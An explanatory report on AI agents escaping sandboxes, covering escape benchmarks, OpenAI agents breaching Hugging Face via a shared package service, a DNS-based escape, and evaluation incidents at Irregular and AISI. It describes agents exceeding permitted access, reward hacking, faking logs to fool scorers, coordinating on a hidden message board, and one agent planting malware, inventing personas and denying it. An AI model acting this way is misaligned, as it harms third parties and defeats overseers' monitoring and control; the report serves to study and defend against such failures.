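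Many of the original attempts cost about $1 each. At that price, all 90 would cost about $90, so a hobbyist could afford to use the test to check a sandbox, and so could anyone who wants a model to attack one.

In a separate experiment, Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness to use. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models greatly, which suggests that models spend much of their early effort finding the weakness. With more tokens, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5.

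An agent may be able to gather some hints by itself. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox whose only outside connections were to language models, and asked it to learn what it could about its surroundings. OpenClaw identified AISI, inferred the operator's full name and mapped part of AISI's cloud systems. It didn't break out, but information about the surrounding software helps an agent decide where to look for flaws.

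### Newer models

Claude Mythos Preview escaped from every scenario at least once, including all ten that depend on software flaws. Anthropic announced the model less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Part of the improvement may come from a token limit 40 times the original, but Opus 4.6 and the newer GPT models had the same limit and never solved a level 4 scenario.

Level 4 was harder than level 5 for these models, even though experts expected level 4 to take a person less time. An operator shouldn't assume that an escape hard for a person will be equally hard for a model.

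Mythos Preview failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had stopped responding after the model damaged it. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because, in real use, a crash would stop the agent and might alert the operator. However, a crash protects other systems only if it happens before the agent reaches them.

The public benchmark no longer distinguishes the strongest models from one another, though AISI keeps a private set of scenarios. The best evidence on later models comes from a smaller test with a different design, described in *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored Help Net Security article by Arnaud Fanthomme of the security company Escape. Fanthomme's team gave four models a budget of $2 per attempt and told them to read a file outside their container. Nine containers had a misconfiguration, and two had none that the team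 knew of.

Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from five of the eight. On the five easiest, Haiku needed less than four minutes and less than 30 cents, and Sonnet 5 took under a minute. No model escaped from the two hardened containers, one of which used gVisor.

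The result comes from a security vendor, which has an interest in showing that configuration matters, but it fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview discovered no new way out of a properly configured, patched sandbox. The main weakness is the limited budget for each attempt. The stronger models tried between seven and 22 things on a container they couldn't escape and then stopped. This is good evidence that a hardened container withstands a brief attempt, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand an agent that works on the problem for weeks.

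### An escape route nobody planned

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that, during development, one model escaped by a route the benchmark's designers hadn't intended. The full paper lists four such routes. The team closed each one and checked the records of successful escapes for more.

These designers were specialists building a test of escape, but they still overlooked details in the surrounding system because they were focused on the weaknesses they had planted. The second layer of isolation kept these mistakes from mattering much. An ordinary team that sets up a container for another purpose will probably overlook more, and may have no second layer.

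### Planted flaws and explicit instructions

The benchmark doesn't estimate how often agents will escape from well-run systems. Its designers planted every weakness, and the software flaws were first listed publicly between 2016 and 2024, so an operator who installs updates should already have removed them. The scenarios leave out unknown flaws, although OpenAI's agents used several in July. Marchand and colleagues also gave the models a fairly simple set-up, so a better-equipped agent might succeed more often.

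Every model had instructions to escape, so the scores also don't measure how often a model would try without being told. Anthropic built a test called Siren to study that. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine work in deliberately weak sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in a fifth to a third of cases.

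Reaching outside isn't always misconduct, since an agent may stumble on an opening while looking for a file. In *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) gives separate figures for models that used outside resources without reasonable grounds to think they were allowed to. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models behave better. It designed the scenarios to be tempting and ran them without its products' safeguards, so the rates in normal use are probably lower.

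Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. A hobbyist can add such a prompt for free, but it doesn't replace a secure sandbox, because a model may ignore the instructions or an attacker may get it to follow others.

### Who makes the easy mistakes

According to AISI, misconfigurations like those in the easy scenarios can easily occur in developer tools, improvised test set-ups and fast-moving prototypes. A small operator is likely to use such tools, often without anyone to check the settings. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code describes options from a light sandbox for single commands to a separate virtual machine, and helps users choose between them, but an inexperienced user could easily choose one that is too weak.

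The desire for convenience makes this worse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the software that surrounds these agents. One project, YoloFS, examined 290 public reports of misuse and found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. Another, ShellSieve, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands posted on GitHub and found that 69% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Both projects found weaknesses in tools people use, but neither compares hobbyists with companies.

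Frontier developers also build prototypes and improvised tests, and far more of them than individuals or small groups do. Suppose a hobbyist misconfigures one container in ten and a developer only one in a thousand (both rates are made up). A hobbyist with one container has a 10% chance of a misconfigured one, while a developer running 10,000 should expect about ten. The developer is therefore much more likely to have at least one misconfigured container, despite its lower error rate. Developers often create many containers from one template, which lets them fix a mistake everywhere at once but also copies any mistake in the template to every container made from it.

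Large developers don't always get the basics right either. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that during the July incident, OpenAI rebuilt a compromised machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after an incident of its own, then added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

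Small operators used to have some protection because they ran weaker models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, both open-weight, escaped in only 16% of attempts. But if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, as the *International AI Safety Report* estimates, they should by now be about as capable as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which escaped every time in the six easiest scenarios.

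Neither kind of operator should rely on a container alone. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. A small operator can follow that advice fairly cheaply, since free software can run a virtual machine on an ordinary computer and SandboxEscapeBench is free to download. A frontier developer has a harder task because it must apply the same standard to thousands of containers without exception.

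Virtual machines can fail too. Fanthomme cites a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for about nine years until the Chinese company Tencent found it with the help of AI. In one setup, the flaw lets a program break out of a virtual machine. Even a flawless virtual machine lets through any connection its operator has allowed, as the seL4 kernel does.

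## OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, many of the sandboxes in which OpenAI trained and tested its models had no direct connection to the internet. They could still reach Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages, because agents needed it to install tools. OpenAI ran its own copy, which could go online to fetch packages. From May onwards, agents used it to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet, and in July they used it to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened, but didn't connect any of it with the break-in until a week after the break-in ended.

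Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical account of what its agents reached and how its staff responded. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on the agents themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

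### A message board nobody planned

On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but its sandbox blocked the links. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to get the files through Artifactory, and left a file of its own there in the process. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found these notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents could write on it without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

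On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI missed this first chance to prevent what followed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the alerts in early July didn't know the board existed or realise how much the messages between agents mattered.

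Outside researchers later found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had also left 18,000 posts on a public German wiki. The posts appeared over six weeks under 3,700 names, and some discussed ways around sandbox restrictions, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The wiki's administrator was deleting pages by June 19. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged the episode as misalignment. The researchers published their findings in September, so anyone relying on OpenAI's August report would not have known all the places its agents had been.

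The May 8 task was ordinary office work, and anyone's agent can run into a link that doesn't open. But a person running one agent at home doesn't have thousands of others sharing the same service, so that agent has no other agents to leave a note for.

### The alert that staff let pass

On June 26, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory through another unknown flaw. The test gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

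OpenAI's security software raised an alert the next day because something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

This was probably the worst of the missed chances, because the responders had already worked out most of what was happening. Their advice is easier to understand given that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about network scanning may have looked like a sign that the test was working. An operator of such tests therefore needs a way to tell whether an attack is on the assigned target, and needs to decide beforehand to stop the test if it isn't.

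The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down late on July 4. Responders investigated on July 5 and found altered settings and an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given the agents control. By July 6 they had reported the flaw to JFrog and brought a fresh copy of Artifactory online, which also wiped the message board.

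OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Its staff had repaired the flaw they knew about, but the agents still shared a service that could reach the internet, and they still had tasks they couldn't complete. The research model behind most of the later activity had also been partly trained while the first message board and its route to the internet were open. An agent reached a public website through the new copy just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the copy came online. The message board was back later that day.

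### The break-in

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most about 6% of the agents used the board, so a developer that first tested a few dozen agents might not have seen this behaviour.

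On July 9, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for going online. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, agents found a flaw in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, which exposed passwords for its internal systems. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on its servers. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

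| Where | What the agents reached |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 production servers, four private code repositories, some private data, and credentials for databases, cloud accounts and staff messaging |
| A customer's application on Modal | Full control of the customer's container, though not of Modal's own platform |
| A user's account at a storage service that OpenAI doesn't name | Space to keep credentials and attack files |
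| OpenAI's research systems | Administrator control of a research cluster and 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |

In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. An agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never went into the live product. Most of the damage was reversible, but agents copied some private data into public datasets, where strangers may have downloaded it.

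Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, two days after they first got into its servers. It may have had unintended help, because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about 1:30 am on July 12, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues' software had identified as the main coordinators. The reviewers suspect that some outside process ended these runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to reconstruct the attack and published an account on July 16 without knowing who was responsible.

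OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

### How OpenAI found out

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. They had gained administrator control of the rebuilt Artifactory on July 13, and nobody at OpenAI noticed for six days.

Monitoring software finally raised an alert at 12:03 pm UTC on July 19, when it detected unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. At about 2:43 pm, agents read the 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring software. At about 4 pm, they took control of the machine running their container through the publicly known flaw that OpenAI had failed to patch. Staff began stopping the tests at 5:37 pm, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The agents did some of their most serious damage inside OpenAI during those hours, so a faster response would have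 limited it.

In a separate run that day, agents using another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that this model was from the same family as Astra.

Early on July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files. When they contacted Hugging Face, the company had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI made its involvement public on July 21.

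OpenAI was slow to detect the breach. It learned that its agents were responsible about nine days after their first command on a Hugging Face server, and eight weeks after their first forbidden internet access. Hugging Face is a much smaller company and had no access to the agents' logs, but it stopped the attack on its own systems within two days. However, Hugging Face had an advantage as the victim, because any intrusion into a production system is suspicious, while OpenAI had to pick out the same activity from a vast amount of permitted hacking.

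Shutting the model down was also slow. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that everything running on that family of research models had stopped, but on July 29 it found another version still in light use. A person with one copy on one machine wouldn't have to track down other versions.

### Why the agents broke out

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to tasks that the agents couldn't solve. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

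According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified weakness can't produce the flag in 30% to 40% of tasks. Yet OpenAI's models never solved only 22% of them. If both figures are right, models must have obtained some flags in ways that the test's designers hadn't intended.

OpenAI's training had rewarded that kind of cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular date, which the site's interface didn't allow. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the date and was also rewarded. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that this kind of probing had become more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Wijk and colleagues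 estimate that this model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

The other 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, though here it ran with reduced safeguards. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated the attack on a Hugging Face server, so the breach wasn't due only to an unusual prototype.

OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Persistence is useful in an agent, but the longer these agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to end up on the board. They also took on each other's goals. One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that Hugging Face wasn't its assigned target, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

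In its first statement, OpenAI described the agents as intent on finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the scoring program worked. They used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scoring program and about 30% as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The reviewers didn't check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap because a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and information about the scoring program.

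Either way, the agents didn't need the attack to get full marks. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so submitting their flags would have been enough. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will leave a system alone when it has nothing to gain by breaking in.

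The last cause OpenAI lists is that it hadn't applied its usual safeguards. The tests ran without the filters that would normally block hacking, the instructions that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds, or the monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

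OpenAI had good reason to switch the filters off for a capability evaluation. Leaving the monitors off is harder to justify, since monitoring need not interfere with a test. The claim that monitors would have caught the agents is plausible, but OpenAI had refined its methods using this incident, so the result probably overstates how well the monitors would handle something unfamiliar. Staff also have to act on alerts. The security software produced one on June 27, but staff let the run continue.

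### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues unusually good access. They visited its premises three times and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 full records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

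The records were far too long for the three reviewers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the reviewers missed for some time, and its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agents in the records. The reviewers saw no sign that it had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. They couldn't run the main research model at all, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

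OpenAI could remove anything from the review that wasn't already public. The reviewers' private report contained over 100 quotations from agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased others. They say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that, when deciding on wording and redactions, they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

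The more serious limit is the review's scope, which OpenAI restricted to the agents' behaviour from June 26 to July 13. This left out the May warnings and the July 19 compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, how it investigated the breach or what it planned to do next. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account for the missed chances. Much of that account is believable, though, because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

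Agents expected the scorer to read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify them. The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found faked results in at least 96 of their records, or about 7%. Both statements could be true if the logs correctly recorded what an agent's tools returned after the agent had tampered with those tools. All the fakes the reviewers found were small tests, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But an operator relies on these records to find out what its agents have done, and agents had already learned to corrupt them.

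### Complaints about OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI's first statement left out much of what security specialists wanted to know. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions two days after the disclosure because the investigation was still under way. Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

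Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, thought the statement was mainly publicity and only secondarily an admission of fault. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he also pointed out that hacking offences generally require someone to break in knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A victim may therefore struggle to hold an operator criminally responsible for what its agents do, whether the operator is a large company or a hobbyist.

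The August report answered many of these complaints with a timeline, often to the minute, and enough detail about the attack for other companies to check their own systems. It didn't explain why the on-call staff let the June 27 run continue, or why the team that noticed the board in May didn't get the message to the right people. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had handled those early signs.

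In the same week as its first statement on the July breach, OpenAI described an escape by another internal model. The model was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task's instructions asked for them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted them there. No attack followed, but the model had treated the sandbox as an obstacle to finishing its work.

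### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI divided its repairs into security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It removed Artifactory from the research environment and now requires risky code to run inside virtual machines surrounded by two separate layers of network controls. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack its defences regularly and find gaps before other agents do.

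Monitors must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, under the 30-minute rule for pausing work. OpenAI also planned to have software stop a test if nobody answered the page, and to build a tool that could halt every test of a given kind across the company. That tool would have helped in July, when blocking ExploitGym completely took until the following day.

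OpenAI is rewarding its models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. These changes address the causes more directly than a stronger sandbox does, but their effect is hard to verify, because a model that has learned to stop in training may not stop on an unfamiliar task.

The new incident rules set out which behaviour staff must report, who must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. They cost far less than rebuilding a research network, and might have prevented the breach on their own if they had been in place in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

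OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident had made its new safeguards more urgent, but that they weren't a direct reaction to that incident alone. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million. An individual whose agent did something similar couldn't pay for such an investigation, and might never find out how the agent had got out.

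### The September escape

An incident tested the new defences within a month. On September 20, OpenAI was training a research model in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes the model's task as identifying the author of a blog post from biographical clues. The search tool kept returning irrelevant results, and the sandbox blocked the model's attempts to reach search engines directly.

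The model then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, and used it to question a public chatbot. After a trial question worked, it sent 18 more. It used 14 to pass on clues about the author. The other four were about searching the web, loading pages and other routes out of the sandbox.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed. OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months.

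| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Way out | A shared service for software packages | A service for looking up internet addresses |
| From first outside contact to the alert | About 11 days | 15 minutes |
| From the alert to stopping the work | Over five and a half hours before staff began | Two and a half hours |
| What the agents reached | 41 Hugging Face servers, several outside accounts and OpenAI's own research systems | A public chatbot |

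OpenAI had clearly become better at detecting incidents. It caught the one in September roughly a thousand times faster than the one in July, even though the method was different from the one it had studied. The September incident also did far less harm, but it involved a single model working on a research question, whereas in July hundreds of agents were working on hacking tasks.

OpenAI had done less well at preventing escape. In both cases the sandbox blocked direct connections but left open a route outside through a supporting service. In its August plan, OpenAI had identified this danger and promised to isolate, restrict or replace such services. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the upgrades after July were insufficient. The slow shutdown was just as worrying. The run continued for five times as long as the 30 minutes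 OpenAI gives staff to dismiss a severe alert. Four of the model's questions were about getting further out, so more time could have made the escape worse.

Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported on October 23 that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. The ban makes unauthorised traffic easier to spot, because no traffic should be leaving. But the September sandbox was already meant to be offline, so the ban helps only if OpenAI has found every service that a model could use to reach the internet. The central off switch that OpenAI described in November addresses the failed shutdown more directly, but only if someone gives the order to use it.

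Zinner asks whether a company that has lost control of a model should decide alone when it is safe to start again. OpenAI made that decision alone on July 7, and its agents were back on the internet by the next day. By October it had better monitoring and much more reason for caution, but the decision was still its own. The assessors it brought in the following month can report what they see but cannot stop a restart.

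## Failures in tests run by outside evaluators

OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach on its own systems. Developers also have outside organisations test their models, partly because outsiders are more independent and can build scenarios the company couldn't build alone. These evaluators often get access to a model before its release, with its hacking filters switched off, and they set up the environment it works in, so the developer depends on them to contain the model. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real companies because one evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

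### The open connection at Irregular

The evaluator was the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on model weights. Its tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target on a simulated network and, as in ExploitGym, must retrieve a flag. The prompts told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about it. OpenAI's agents had escaped in July through an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude only had to use a connection that was already open.

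Anthropic began looking for such problems on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own. It found the first suspicious records that same day and stopped all its hacking tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs.

| Model | Runs | What it reached | What it did once the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
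| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company that shared the fictional target's name, including credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, then a security company's infrastructure | Reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | 1 | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

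Anthropic considered the effects of the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious. In all four runs, the model's reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but in two it still concluded that the company must be part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report hadn't mentioned any deletion.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To do this, it needed an account, an email address and, apparently, a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet wasn't real, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. PyPI's security systems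 removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed it, including one at a company that scans new packages for malware. The model used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing its report, and neither had detected the intrusion. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching live would have had time to step in. But Anthropic's checks afterwards mostly covered only samples, and there were just six such runs among 141,006. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening any of the six.

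In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its full review in July had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs, and the longest time an incident went undetected to about seven months.

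Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but finding incidents the company already knew about is fairly weak evidence that the search would catch unknown ones.

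### When each company knew and when it told the public

Irregular had tested other developers' models in the same environment. On July 29 it told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also got online during a test and broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on August 4 and said the model had found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data but was still investigating.

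Meta confirmed its own case the next day, after the technology news site The Information reported it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and altered its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, that the model had not escaped a sandbox, and that no problems remained unresolved.

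Google took the longest to disclose its incidents. On September 18 it confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. The Wall Street Journal found that Google had known since July and disclosed the break-ins only when the newspaper asked (cited in Willison, 2026). In one case Gemini guessed passwords, and in the other two it found credentials in a public code repository. Google said the incidents didn't warrant public disclosure because Gemini had stopped each time once it determined that the company was real, and had done no harm.

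| Developer | When its models broke in | When it found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | August | September 9 |
| OpenAI | Not stated | July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Not stated in August | Not stated in August | August 5 |
| Google | May | By July | September 18 |

Google probably had no legal duty to disclose these break-ins, which fell far below the reporting thresholds in California and New York. But it overlooked what disclosure had already achieved that summer. Anthropic calls its own review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but it started the review in response to OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had judged its breach not worth publishing, Anthropic might not have found out about the open connection for months. Google's silence also kept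 useful evidence from other developers, who were all trying to produce a model that stops when it discovers a real target.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was surprised by how long detection took and by the lack of real-time monitoring (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Her surprise was reasonable. These companies were running hacking tests because they thought their models might be good at hacking, and a tool that cut off unexpected internet traffic would have stopped all the Irregular incidents.

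Four of the largest developers had relied on the same outside firm to keep these tests offline, so one mistake by that firm exposed all four. But when developers share an evaluator, one repair also fixes a fault for all of them once somebody notices it.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. It deliberately gave the models internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, including the freedom to download tools. It also switched off the developers' hacking filters, as it normally did in such tests.

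Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The gap is wide, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files for them to reuse. Later agents found and used these. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. So a single bad run could make later ones worse, much as the message board did at OpenAI.

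In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which it tried to plant malicious code in software that other people would install. It picked an open-source project unrelated to the test, proposed a change containing hidden malicious code, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also sent real people messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. When somebody publicly warned that the change contained malware, Mythos 5 denied it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

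The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious and ran the code in an isolated environment. The agent could briefly access that environment but could not reach anything important from it. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being careful.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, and none of them tried to break out or attack those systems. This isolation did not protect people elsewhere on the internet, because AISI had deliberately left the agents' internet access open.

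On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began checking the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, a much faster response than OpenAI's on July 19.

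However, the alert came up to three days after the agents' first unsanctioned actions. It also came from general security monitoring, not from anything built to watch the test. An agent that used only ordinary connections might not have triggered it, so AISI was somewhat lucky. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and other affected parties, then published its account a week after the alert. By then it had scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

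AISI accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and said it hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Setup errors or failures of behaviour

In its July report, Anthropic described the Irregular incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the prompts had told Claude that it couldn't reach the internet and had set no limits on where to look for the flag. It argued that test environments often contain realistic details, so a model that believed the prompts could mistake real systems on the internet for part of the test.

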